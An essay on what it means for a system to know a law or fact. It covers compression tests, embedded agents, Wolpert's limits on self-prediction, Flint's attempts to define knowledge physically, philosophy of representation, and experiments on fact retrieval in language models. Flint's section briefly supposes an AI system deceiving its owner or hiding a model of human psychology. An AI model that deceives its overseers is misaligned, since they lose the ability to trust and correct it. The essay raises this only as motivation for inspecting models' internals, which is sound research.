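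Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of products up to 100 times 100 has 10,000 entries and takes about 70,000 bits. The method taught in school needs only the ten-by-ten table and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits, and it works for numbers of any length. Choi divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs by the description length. For the school method, this ratio is about 6.6n/800 for numbers with n digits, so it grows without limit as n increases. The ratio for a table shrinks towards zero as the table gets larger.

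The raw record of the ring grows by 1,000 bits at every tick, so a system that stores it is memorising. A system with a short description passes the test only if it can apply that description to new cases. An interpreter with the rule passes if it accepts any starting row of any length. The rule with one fixed starting state does not pass, even though it reproduces the whole history from a short description. Each state of the ring follows from the one before, so the outputs aren't independent. Choi excludes pseudo-random number generators for the same reason.

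This also explains how the ring's law can itself be a lookup table. The table has only eight entries, but the ring uses them at every cell and every tick. Choi also attributes the difference between a table and an algorithm to reuse, and shminux identifies a law by the same feature.

The test works badly for facts that can't be compressed. Suppose a technician sets the ring's starting state by tossing a coin 1,000 times and learns the results by heart. There is almost certainly no description much shorter than the list. The technician can give the value of any cell on request, and could use the list to repair the ring after a power cut. Most people would say the technician knows the starting state, but by Choi's definition this is memorising, since a longer ring would need a longer list. The same is true of a friend's telephone number and most of the rocks on a navigator's chart.

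Choi could reply that the definition was meant for knowing a *domain*, such as multiplication, not single facts. That seems fair, but it makes compression a mark of knowing a law, which must be compact to count as one, rather than a condition on knowledge in general.

Even for laws, the test is too strict in one way. Choi says a circuit for adding numbers of a fixed length computes sums without knowing addition, because longer numbers would need a larger circuit. By that standard, the box with the squaring mechanism would not know the law of falling bodies if its gears could only handle times up to ten seconds, even though resetting one part would adapt all its answers to the Moon. Choi allows that a sufficiently large range is enough in practice, but doesn't give a figure.

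The test is also too lenient, because it ignores truth. A stretch of a Rule 110 ring could hold a table with one wrong bit, so that 000 leads to 1 instead of 0. With an interpreter, this table could produce an endless variety of predictions from a description of fixed length, and many of them would be false. Choi accepts this and calls such a system "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer". A truly random source also technically passes. Choi judges correctness separately, relative to the domain, but a definition of *knowing* a law should include it.

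### Models that include their owner

An observer that knows an accurate and compact law still has the problem of predicting a world that includes itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, calls this the problem of *embedded world-models* and compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game and can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy lives in the real world, so she is smaller than her environment and made of the same stuff. A fully detailed model of her world would have to include a fully detailed model of her, which would be as big as she is.

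This is a problem for the standard theory of learning from evidence, in which a Bayesian reasoner starts with a collection of complete hypotheses about the world and shifts probability between them as observations come in. Emmy can't store even one hypothesis in full detail, so the truth may not be in her collection. Her predictions can still be almost as good as those of her best hypothesis, but her probabilities may swing back and forth for ever, and her estimates of hidden causes may be badly wrong.

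Even a part with enough room to store a model of the whole may be unable to make an accurate one, because the whole can react to the model. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone mapping the final route of a road still under construction, whose builders will see the map and intend to prove it wrong. However much paper the mapmaker has, no map can be accurate, because the builders will choose a different route from the one it shows.

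Emmy can still hold the right law. *Embedded Agency* allows that an agent smaller than the world might have the true physics and initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very approximately. The 100-cell stretch with its 32-bit description is in this position. Such an agent is uncertain about what follows from its own beliefs. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't permit this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything its beliefs imply.

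Later work has recovered part of the Bayesian picture for idealised agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will perceive, and so treat themselves as part of the universe they are learning about. Their hypotheses can then include the true universe, even when it contains other agents that are predicting them in turn. The theory uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. No physical agent has such an oracle, so the result doesn't show how Emmy could do the same.

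### Wolpert's inference devices

David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, has proved limits on models that include themselves, and these limits hold however large or fast the model is. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) begins with what observing, predicting, remembering and controlling have in common. Someone who can do any of these can be set up to consider a yes-or-no question and will then answer it correctly.

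Let U be the set of possible histories of a universe, where each history u covers all of time. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on U:

- the setup function X(u), which gives the question under consideration and the arrangement of any apparatus;
- the conclusion function Y(u), which gives the answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no, with each answer occurring in at least one history.

Let Γ(u) be the quantity of interest, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is clear or cloudy at noon. The device *infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" In symbols, Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ, for every history u in which X(u) = x.

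On the ring, X might be the pattern in the 100-cell stretch at tick 100. Y might be the value of one cell at tick 400, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no.

Wolpert's first result is that every device has something it can't infer. The proof takes Γ to be the device's own conclusion, Y. To infer Y, the device would need a setup for the question "Is the device's answer no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because its answer isn't no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because its answer is no, so no setup can guarantee a correct answer.

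The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces and positions in nature and could calculate the whole future from them. Wolpert's result means that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it predicts, even if that universe were finite and deterministic. The proof doesn't rely on chaos, quantum mechanics or any limit on computing power. A second intellect might be able to infer what the first cannot, but adding more intellects doesn't remove the limit, because together they count as one device, and there will be something that device cannot infer either.

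The second result is that two devices, say Alice and Bob, can't both infer each other's conclusions if each can be set up in any way regardless of how the other is set up. If they could, we could ask Alice whether Bob's answer is yes, and her answer would have to match his. We could also ask Bob whether Alice's answer is no, and his answer would have to be the opposite of hers. Since any two setups can occur together, there is a history in which we ask both questions, and the two answers would have to be both the same and different.

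Wolpert also defines *strong inference*, which is closer to one computer emulating another. A device strongly infers a second device if it can put the second into any chosen setup and still correctly answer questions about the second's conclusion. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups are connected.

These are limits on guarantees, and some of them become much weaker if near-certainty is enough. Wolpert gives an example with 16 possible histories in which two devices infer each other with an accuracy as close to perfect as one likes, even though any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. The example works by making the troublesome combinations of setups very rare. If the two setups are statistically independent and each device has two equally likely setups, the product of the two accuracies can't exceed 1/4, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing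 and 1 is perfect.

Under Wolpert's definition, a device can infer something even if it gives the right answer by accident, so inferring something falls well short of knowing it. This makes the impossibility results stronger, because devices sometimes cannot meet even this easy standard. The theorems still allow a part of the ring to hold all eight bits of Rule 110 correctly, even if it cannot answer every question about its own next answer.

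### Programs that print themselves

Self-reproducing programs may look like counterexamples. A *quine*, named after W. V. Quine, is a program that prints its own complete text, and quines are easy to write. An English instruction can do the same: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it reproduces the whole instruction. It avoids an endless series of copies within copies because it uses the quoted words twice, once as an instruction to follow and once as text to copy.

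The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result behind this, his *second recursion theorem*, in 1938. For any computable procedure f that turns the text of one program into the text of another, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f turns a text into a program that prints that text, then e is a quine. If f turns a description into a procedure for building the machine described, e corresponds to the self-reproducing automaton designed by John von Neumann, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

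A quine reproduces its own text, which is a fixed description like the ring's eight-bit table. It doesn't reproduce the full state of the computer running it, which changes at every step and includes the half-finished printout. Breuer's theorem is about states of that kind, so a quine doesn't conflict with it. A quine doesn't conflict with Wolpert's results either, because it doesn't have to answer a question about its own answer.

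Kleene's theorem can do more than produce a copy of some text. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, uses it to prove that a universe could contain a computer that simulates that entire universe, including the computer itself. The proof assumes that a computer could calculate how the universe develops, and that the universe can contain a computer that can run any program. Wolpert also proved the limits on inference devices, and the two results are compatible.

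Wolpert notes that anyone watching the simulation would see a delayed version of their own universe, moving more slowly than the original. If the computer must answer at noon whether that same answer will be "no", the simulation won't have reached noon in time to help. The computer must also be able to add memory whenever it needs more, so that it can later hold a full description of an earlier, smaller state of the universe. The ring is fixed at 1,000 cells, so no part of it could simulate the whole in this way from an arbitrary starting state.

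## Why likeness and shared information do not add up to knowledge

A stretch of 100 cells has room to store the law of the whole ring, but storing a law may not be enough for knowing it. Someone studying the ring from outside would need a way to tell a stretch that knows something from one that doesn't. Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, took up this problem in a series of posts, *The accumulation of knowledge* (Flint, 2021). He imagines a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. Someone claims that knowledge is accumulating in one region of the container, and Flint asks what physical fact would make the claim true.

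His interest is partly practical, because machine learning can produce systems whose makers don't understand how they work. He would like to know whether, say, a robot vacuum cleaner has acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology. Questioning the machine won't help if it might be deceiving its owner, so he wants a definition of knowledge that applies to its internal workings. In the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), he requires any definition that uses notions such as agent or computer to explain them in physical terms. Flint tried four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

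### Resemblance

Flint's first proposal is that knowledge accumulates in a region as the region comes to look more like the whole system. His example is a sailing ship of a few hundred years ago, whose crew are drawing the nearby coast on paper. On this proposal, the knowledge on board grows as the lines on the paper come to match the coastline. One could test for this kind of resemblance by checking whether the brightness of each point on a map helps to predict the brightness of the corresponding point on the ground.

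The counterexample is a chart saved as a computer file. The electric charges in the memory cells still depend on the shape of the coast, but nobody could discover that by comparing the cells with the coast at a single moment. One reader replied that a textbook in an unfamiliar language is also hard to recognise. That seems fair, since Flint had said he wasn't looking for a practical method of detection.

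A deeper problem is that a single snapshot can't show whether the file depends on the coast. Suppose the file is 1,000 bits long and we toss a coin 1,000 times. A 1,000-bit key can turn the tosses into the chart by marking which digits to flip. With the right key, any string of that length is a coded chart of the coast. The file differs from the tosses because it would have been different if the coast had been different.

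### Mutual information

Flint's second definition uses many runs of the container instead of one snapshot. Under it, knowledge accumulates in a region when the *mutual information* between the region and its surroundings increases. Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other. For example, a computer in the container might use a camera to find an object and record its position. If we repeat this with the object in many different places, the state of the computer's memory will vary with the object's position, and we can measure that connection without knowing how the memory encodes the position.

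Suppose that each winter's storms leave the safe channel on the north or south side of a sandbar, with equal probability. A navigator checks in spring, but her memory of which side it is on is wrong one time in ten, whichever side that is. A rock on the shore also holds a trace of the channel's position, because the current strips weed from the side facing the channel. That trace is also wrong one time in ten.

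Before anyone consults either copy, the uncertainty about the channel is 1 bit. If a yes-or-no question has probability p of one answer, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

After someone consults a copy, there is a 10% chance that the channel is on the other side. The remaining uncertainty is H(0.1), or about 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. It is the same for the navigator's memory and for the rock, because the calculation does not depend on what holds the copy or what happens to it afterwards.

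Flint's own counterexample is the computer's outer case. The light that reaches the camera also strikes the case and disturbs its electrons and chemical bonds, so the case comes to share information with the object's position. In the same way, a rock in orbit accumulates information about human affairs from light reflected off the Earth.

Readers suggested two ways to save the definition. One noted that a slightly less precise measurement would miss these delicate traces, whereas a computer's memory survives small disturbances. The difference is real, but many faint traces can add up to a strong one. A microscopic mark that is right 51% of the time carries only about 0.0003 bits about the channel. If the errors are independent, a majority vote of about 4,100 such marks is right 90% of the time, which brings the total to at least 0.53 bits. Another reader pointed out that other light also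 strikes the rock, and that unpredictable interference acts like a secret key. Interference that flips each mark exactly half the time removes all the information, but interference that flips a mark one time in ten still leaves 0.53 bits.

The definition also has trouble with self-knowledge. A computer that photographs its own processor with an electron microscope and draws the circuit diagram is surely learning something. But everything, even an ordinary rock, has perfect mutual information with itself, so the computer's score doesn't rise. A reader suggested comparing one part of the computer with the rest instead. This solves the problem of the circuit diagram but not that of the rock in orbit.

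A commenter called duck_master accepted the odd result that a rock knows about human affairs, if we consider the rock in enough physical detail. Another commenter asked how anything could then lack knowledge. duck_master answered that a thing can lack knowledge of a *particular* fact if it has no relationship to that fact. Flint replied that he wanted to know what an AI system is ready to act on. Video recordings of people would worry him less than a working model of how people think, even if the recordings contained all the data needed to build that model.

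duck_master then proposed that information is ready for action when its representation is simple enough. Flint answered with a piece of wood on which someone has carved the moon's position over many nights. The notches are very simple, but they don't enable anyone to do what a textbook of Newtonian mechanics does, even if the textbook is in a complicated computer format. In the terms used earlier, the wood is a record, and the textbook contains a law.

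Mutual information is especially bad at detecting knowledge of laws. It measures how one thing varies with another across many runs. If gravity is the same in every run, nothing can share any information with it, so a physics student and a pebble both score zero on gravity. The student can score higher only if gravity differs between runs. With equal numbers of runs on the Earth and on the Moon, a student who always worked out which formula applied would share one bit with gravity. Anyone who uses this measure to look for knowledge of a law therefore has to decide which other laws might have held.

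### Digital abstraction layers

Flint's third definition tries to capture what makes a computer's memory easier to read than its case. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in many ways, but engineers sort these arrangements into two groups, "high" and "low". Someone who knows which group every cell is in can predict the computer's next step without knowing where any electron is. Flint calls this kind of grouping a *digital abstraction layer*. The four bases in DNA are another example. Most groupings don't allow such predictions. In Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional relative of the ring, knowing whether each row has an odd or even number of live cells isn't enough to predict whether those numbers will be odd or even at the next step.

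On this definition, knowledge is the mutual information between the states of such a layer and the detailed state of the whole system. The marks light leaves on a computer's case no longer count as knowledge, because they don't form a layer with its own predictable steps.

One reader pointed out that the whole system includes the layer, so a full description of the system determines the layer's state. The mutual information between them therefore equals the uncertainty about the layer's state, and a 1,000-bit memory filled by coin tosses gets the maximum score of 1,000 bits. Comparing the layer only with things outside it would fix this, but would also exclude the computer's knowledge of its own circuits.

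Flint's counterexample is a computer that records everything its camera sees and does nothing else. It would score higher on mutual information with the world than a person who forgets most observations but builds a useful model from them. No calculation on stored data can increase the data's mutual information with the world, and most useful calculations reduce it.

Suppose the navigator checks the channel three times, and each check independently has a 10% chance of error. Her three results together carry about 0.86 bits. If she writes down only the majority verdict, she keeps about 0.82 bits, because the verdict doesn't show whether all three checks agreed. By this measure, she knew more before she reached a conclusion. But the helmsman needs to know which side to steer for, and the verdict gives a usable answer.

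### Effects on action

Under the fourth definition in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021), which does not rely on information theory, knowledge accumulates as a system's actions become more finely tuned to one particular state of its environment. Flint's first example is a computer with enough power to send a satellite a single message. At first, it would do about equally well wherever the satellite was. As it gathers observations, it aims at one position, and the message will miss if the satellite is anywhere else. So as a system learns, its success depends more on its picture of the environment being correct.

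Flint turns this into a test. A computer-driven go-kart sees a right turn coming and plans its steering. Just as it enters the turn, we freeze the world and swap the turn for a left one. We compare how well the kart handles the left turn with how well it would have done had the turn been a left all along. Suppose it would have taken 6 seconds with warning but takes 9 after the swap. The 3-second loss shows that it had accumulated some knowledge of the turn. A cruder kart, which drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course, does equally badly either way, so it has no such knowledge. Adding a data recorder to the crude kart does not change how it drives, so under this test the recorder adds no knowledge, which answers the previous counterexample.

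The test has other weaknesses, though. A tree that has grown leaning into a steady west wind would do worse if moved to a place with an east wind than if it had grown there, but few people would call its lean knowledge of the wind. The test can also miss knowledge of laws. A driver who understands how grip depends on speed can use that understanding in both turns, so swapping the turns doesn't reveal it. We would have to swap the road surface for one that behaves differently.

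Flint rejects the definition because of the sailing ship example. The crew draw an accurate chart, but the ship sinks before anyone uses it. No action ever depends on the chart, so by this definition no knowledge accumulated. Flint finds that strange, because anyone who had gone aboard could have seen the chart taking shape.

A commenter called Pattern saw no problem, since the crew acquired information and then lost it. Flint replied that he would like to say this, but if knowledge depends on later action, the crew never had any knowledge to lose. The same problem arises for the vacuum cleaner, because Flint would be concerned to find a model of human psychology inside it even if it never acted on the model.

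### What the crew would have done

Rohin Shah, who summarised Flint's posts for the Alignment Newsletter, describes the lost chart as the main problem for the fourth definition. An obvious response is that the crew would have used the chart if the ship had survived. When a reader asked in the discussion of Shah's summary why counterfactuals couldn't solve the problem, the reply was that Flint would probably object that nobody has said what a counterfactual is when all we have is a closed physical system and a region within it.

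This objection is weak, because all of Flint's definitions after the first already rely on counterfactuals. Measuring mutual information takes many runs with different arrangements, and the go-kart test depends on a hypothetical turn. Flint answered the suggestion by imagining a ship heading into a storm that is certain to destroy it. But a wine glass always kept in thick padding is still fragile, even if it is certain that nobody will ever drop it, and a chart can be usable in the same sense.

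The imagined user is harder to specify. An ordinary sailor could use the chart but not the microscopic marks on a rock, while a vastly more intelligent reader with unlimited time might be able to use both. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought that we credit the ship with knowledge because we expect people who can read maps to be around. A definition would then have to include a model of those possible readers. Flint accepted that knowledge is relative to a goal, but still thought there must be an objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artifact that carries deep facts about the universe in a form any intelligent species could decode.

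John Wentworth suggested a way to describe what a chart does for its reader. Suppose a medieval smith chooses an action for every possible composition of the iron, but must choose the same action for any two compositions the smith can't tell apart. A note that identifies the composition removes some of those constraints. A chart removes the same kind of constraint for a navigator before she acts on it, so it has value even if she never sails. But this describes what the chart offers an agent, and Flint wanted a definition that didn't start with one.

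### Information that helps a system survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, look for the relevant goal in the system itself. They count only the information a system needs to keep existing, which they call *semantic information*. To find it, they scramble the connection between the system and its environment and see whether the system does worse.

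If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble within a year. Hurricanes moved to other warm seas are about as likely to last another hour. But birds that remember where they hid food are more likely to die if we move them to an unfamiliar forest. The birds' memories therefore contain semantic information, while the rocks and hurricanes have little or none.

In the formal version, Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how well the system is surviving, which they call its *viability*. They use the negative of the system's entropy, because there are far fewer ways to arrange the atoms of a living thing than those of a dead one. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information we could keep without changing the system's viability at a chosen later time.

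In one of their examples, food is in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows exactly where. The agent therefore has log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information about the food's location. But it can eat any food within one step of it, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places. These cases have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which come to about 1.37 bits. Another agent has one bit about where its food is and 1,000 bits about things that make no difference to it, so only one of its 1,001 bits is semantic.

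This method separates the navigator from the rock on the shore, although both carry 0.53 bits of information about the channel. If we scramble her memory, she will choose the wrong side half the time instead of one time in ten, and may drown. Scrambling the pattern of weed makes no difference to the rock. The method also excludes the computer's case and the unused data recorder. A system can even be misinformed, meaning that its information harms it, as when a mutant bacterium senses food and swims away from it.

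The sinking ship is still a problem, because if the storm destroys the ship whatever is on the chart, scrambling the chart makes no difference to the ship's survival. The satellite tracker is also a problem, since a computer can miss a satellite and remain intact. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the measure of viability, the timescale and the boundary of the system. Their method also does not address whether the system has an internal model, so it can show that a bird depends on information about its food without showing whether the bird has encoded any law.

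### Information with a function

The American philosopher Fred Dretske started from a much stricter idea of information. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) defines a signal as carrying the information that something is the case only if the probability that it is the case is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 without the signal. A copy with a 10% error rate therefore doesn't carry the information that the channel is on the north side, whether the copy is in the navigator's memory or on the rock.

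One of Dretske's reasons for requiring a probability of 1 is that information should survive copying. Suppose we accepted a probability of 0.9, and a clerk copied the navigator's answer with another 10% chance of error. Each step would meet the threshold, but the clerk's copy would be right only 82% of the time. Critics may say that nothing in real life has a probability of 1. Dretske replies that we always hold some conditions fixed, such as the spring in a meter not breaking, and he admits that our choice of conditions is partly arbitrary or pragmatic.

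For Dretske, information exists whether or not anyone can extract it, so a perfectly reliable trace on a rock would carry information. Knowledge is a *belief* caused by information, and the feature of the signal that carries the information must be the feature that causes the belief. If a friend's secret knock is three quick raps, a pause and three more, you know your friend is at the door only if that pattern causes your belief. If any knock would have convinced you, you don't know who is there.

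Forming a belief also involves discarding information. A computer that recognises the letter A has to ignore its size, colour and angle. If it passed on everything it received, Dretske argues, it wouldn't be recognising anything. Dretske's account handles the data recorder better than mutual information does, because it counts the navigator's loss of 0.04 bits as part of reaching a conclusion.

Beliefs can be false, but information in Dretske's sense can't be, so he needs a further account of what beliefs mean. He compares them to maps. Blue ink on a map stands for water because map-makers use it to carry that information, even where one of them has carelessly drawn a lake in the wrong place. Similarly, when a child learns to recognise birds, some structure in the brain acquires the role of carrying the information that something is a bird. If an aeroplane later triggers that structure, the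 child falsely believes that the aeroplane is a bird.

This account fits the case of the sunken chart. Before the ship sank, the chart's blue ink had the function of standing for water, and information had caused beliefs in the crew who surveyed the coast. The rock has no such function. A data recorder has the function of carrying information, so requiring a function wouldn't be enough to exclude it, but it forms no beliefs.

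The drawback is that function depends on history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories generally take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid such theories because they want to assess a system by its present workings, whatever its origin. An investigator with only the alien artifact and no record of its makers would have to infer its function. Flint's container makes this easier, because an observer could in principle watch everything that happened in it.

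de Sá Pereira, following the philosopher Tyler Burge, objects that Dretske's approach makes representation trivial by extending it to bacteria. This matters less for Flint's purposes, because he already counts what natural selection has built into genomes as a kind of knowledge.

### Newman's objection

Function explains why some things serve to represent others, but a chart also works because its layout matches the coast. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that a match in structure, by itself, establishes almost nothing. He was arguing against Bertrand Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the physical world.

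Suppose a chart shows a lighthouse, a church, a buoy and a wreck, in that order from north to south, and we name any four pebbles from a bag after them. Let R hold between two pebbles whenever the first one's landmark is north of the second one's. R is just a list of six pairs, but it gives the pebbles the same structure as the landmarks. Shaking the bag doesn't change R, because R doesn't depend on where the pebbles are. So the claim that *some* relation among the pebbles matches the order of the landmarks implies only that there are at least four pebbles. Bueno and Meier make the general point that any structure can be made to fit if there are enough objects.

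If we can choose the relations freely, anything of the right size resembles anything else. The same problem arose with the key that turned coin tosses into a chart.

Philosophers disagree about how much this damages Russell's view. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that Newman's charge of triviality doesn't show that structural knowledge is uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, our knowledge shrinks to a claim about how many things there are. On the second, we know how the relations between objects are structured without knowing which objects they are, which is far from trivial.

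For charts and brains, the obvious remedy is to restrict which relations count. *Structural Representation Again* (2013) considers allowing only *natural* relations, in David Lewis's sense, which would exclude an arbitrary list of pairs. Bueno and Meier rely on real physical relations that people can experience. Either restriction would exclude R while keeping distance on a chart. But neither is enough for knowledge, as Craik's emptying pool and electrified cat show, because the pattern they share is a natural one.

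### Correspondence that a system exploits

In *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, the British philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that a match in structure helps determine what something represents only if the system uses the match. The pebbles don't meet this condition because nothing responds to R, whereas a navigator's chart does because the navigator measures distances on it and steers accordingly.

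Egan sets out the fuller account that Shea later developed. It begins with a *task function*, an outcome that a system produces robustly, across a range of circumstances. Someone designed the system to produce this outcome, or a process such as learning or natural selection stabilised it, or it has helped the system to persist. The system represents something when its internal states also stand in an exploitable relation (a match in structure or a correlation) to relevant features of the environment, and the way it processes those states is crucial to how it performs the task.

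Artiga (2026) examines the view that representing something by using a structural match differs in kind from merely detecting it. Flint's go-karts illustrate the difference. The crude kart has a detector, a switch that closes when the kart hits a wall and so correlates with the wall at that moment. The better kart plans using states that match the shape of the turn ahead. Both karts can count as representing something on Shea's account, but the crude one gets no credit under Flint's test.

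Most of Flint's counterexamples cause no trouble here. A chart in a computer file counts if a navigation program uses the relations between the stored numbers. Marks on a rock or a computer's case don't count, and neither does a recording that nothing consults. The sunken chart is less clear. People design charts for navigation, and sailors have long relied on the match between charts and coasts, so a new chart can plausibly have that function too. But if use requires that this particular chart has guided a ship, it doesn't count.

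The account can also distinguish the two sealed boxes for falling stones, because only the one that squares and multiplies uses a part that corresponds to the strength of gravity.

Flint's vacuum cleaner remains the hardest case. Suppose training has left it with an accurate model of human psychology that has never affected what it does. On a strict reading of Shea, the model represents nothing, because nothing has yet exploited its match with human psychology. But the owner would want to know about the model before the vacuum cleaner started to use it, and whether it could start depends on whether its existing mechanisms can reach the model.

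## Facts stored inside a system that it cannot use

Suppose a clerk packs an encyclopedia into the hold of a sailing ship, seals the hatch and tells nobody on board. The ship now contains a correct article on tides, in the crew's language. The ship could still run aground because nobody on board knew when the tide would turn, so the article's presence is not evidence that the crew knew.

A ship whose tide rule is in a book locked in a chest has *storage* without *use*. *Retrieval* is the step between them, which brings the stored content to where other parts of the ship can respond to it, as when a sailor opens the book and reads aloud. Retrieval can fail even if the rule is stored perfectly, and a retrieved rule can still go unused, for instance if the helmsman isn't listening.

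So a system doesn't know a fact just because the fact is stored inside it. One might object that the system merely carries the encyclopedia, and that storage is different when it is part of the machinery that does the thinking. Experiments on language models can help assess this objection. The objection also assumes that being inside the system matters, and there is a well-known philosophical argument against that assumption.

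### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook in which he writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address in it and walks there too.

Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she consulted her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. An opponent could say that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address, but then every explanation of his behaviour would need an extra step about the notebook, and nobody adds such a step about Inga's memory.

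Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person could look up as a belief. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, and he can get at its contents easily and accepts them automatically. Each entry is there because he consciously endorsed it earlier, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this is necessary. The encyclopedia in the hold is neither consulted nor easy to reach, even though it is inside the ship, whereas Otto regularly consults his notebook and can reach it easily even though it is outside his body.

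Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, their reply to Clark, with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is to infer that something is part of a thinking system from its close interaction with one. The nerves leading to a muscle interact closely with it, but they are not part of the muscle.

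Adams and Aizawa hold that a process is cognitive because of its own nature. It must involve *nonderived content*, which is meaning that doesn't depend on social convention the way the meaning of words in a notebook does. It must also be the right kind of causal process, and they think the evidence shows that brains process information differently from notebooks and DVD players. They offer this as an empirical claim and admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

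Clark defended the extended mind in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006), as did Piredda in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (2017). Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the coupling-constitution fallacy. They seem to be right about Otto, since Clark and Chalmers rely on his notebook playing the same role as Inga's memory, not just on his keeping it close. Adams and Aizawa can still answer that the roles are only roughly the same, because human memory has its own patterns of forgetting and recall.

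Whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind may stay in dispute, but the question about knowledge is easier because we partly choose where a system's boundary lies. We can draw it around Otto and his notebook, so that the address is inside the system and guides where it goes, or around his body alone, so that the address is outside and Otto can reliably find it out. Either way, he gets to 53rd Street. Redrawing the boundary doesn't help the ship's crew use the article on tides, because the ship lacks a working connection between the stored content and whatever steers.

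### Biographies that a model could recite

A language model stores what it has learned in the same connections that it uses to produce every word. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether such a system can use everything it has stored, using facts about 100,000 invented people.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model from scratch to predict the text of people's biographies. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. In the simplest version, each person had one short biography, which stated these six facts in that order and gave the person's name only at the start. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the model further on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half.

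The model had memorised the biographies. Given the text leading up to a fact, it predicted the start of that fact more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, which came straight after the name, and got only a third of those right. A model more than five times as large also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies. But when each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

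To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used *probes*, simple predictors trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the words just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to almost 100%. The model had tied the employer to the whole set of preceding facts and not to the person. In the model trained on varied biographies, probes could read all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

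People store some things this way too. Many of us can say which letter comes before "s" only by reciting part of the alphabet. The model could likewise retrieve the employer, but only from one long cue, which a question about the person didn't supply.

Whether a system can use a fact also depends on what else it has learned. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with varied biographies to the training text and left the original people's biographies unchanged. In one comparison, accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%.

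Researchers now design their training around this result. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses 200 to 300 short generated documents about each invented entity in each language, and cites Allen-Zhu and Li as the reason for the variety. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that continuing to train a model on a small collection of texts is ineffective, and proposes first using those texts to generate a larger collection. But variety doesn't always solve the problem. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) that recalled only 62.7% of the facts in its new training documents, even after sophisticated rewriting of those documents.

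### Facts that work in one direction

A model trained on paraphrases of a fact can retrieve it only in the ways those paraphrases cover. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained the language model GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They gave 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the description before the name. The model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. For facts it had learned with the name first, it was right 50% of the time in the trained direction and 0% in reverse.

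Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text. In another test, they put "A is B" in the prompt, and models easily inferred "B is A". The models could therefore make this inference, but they didn't apply it to facts stored during training.

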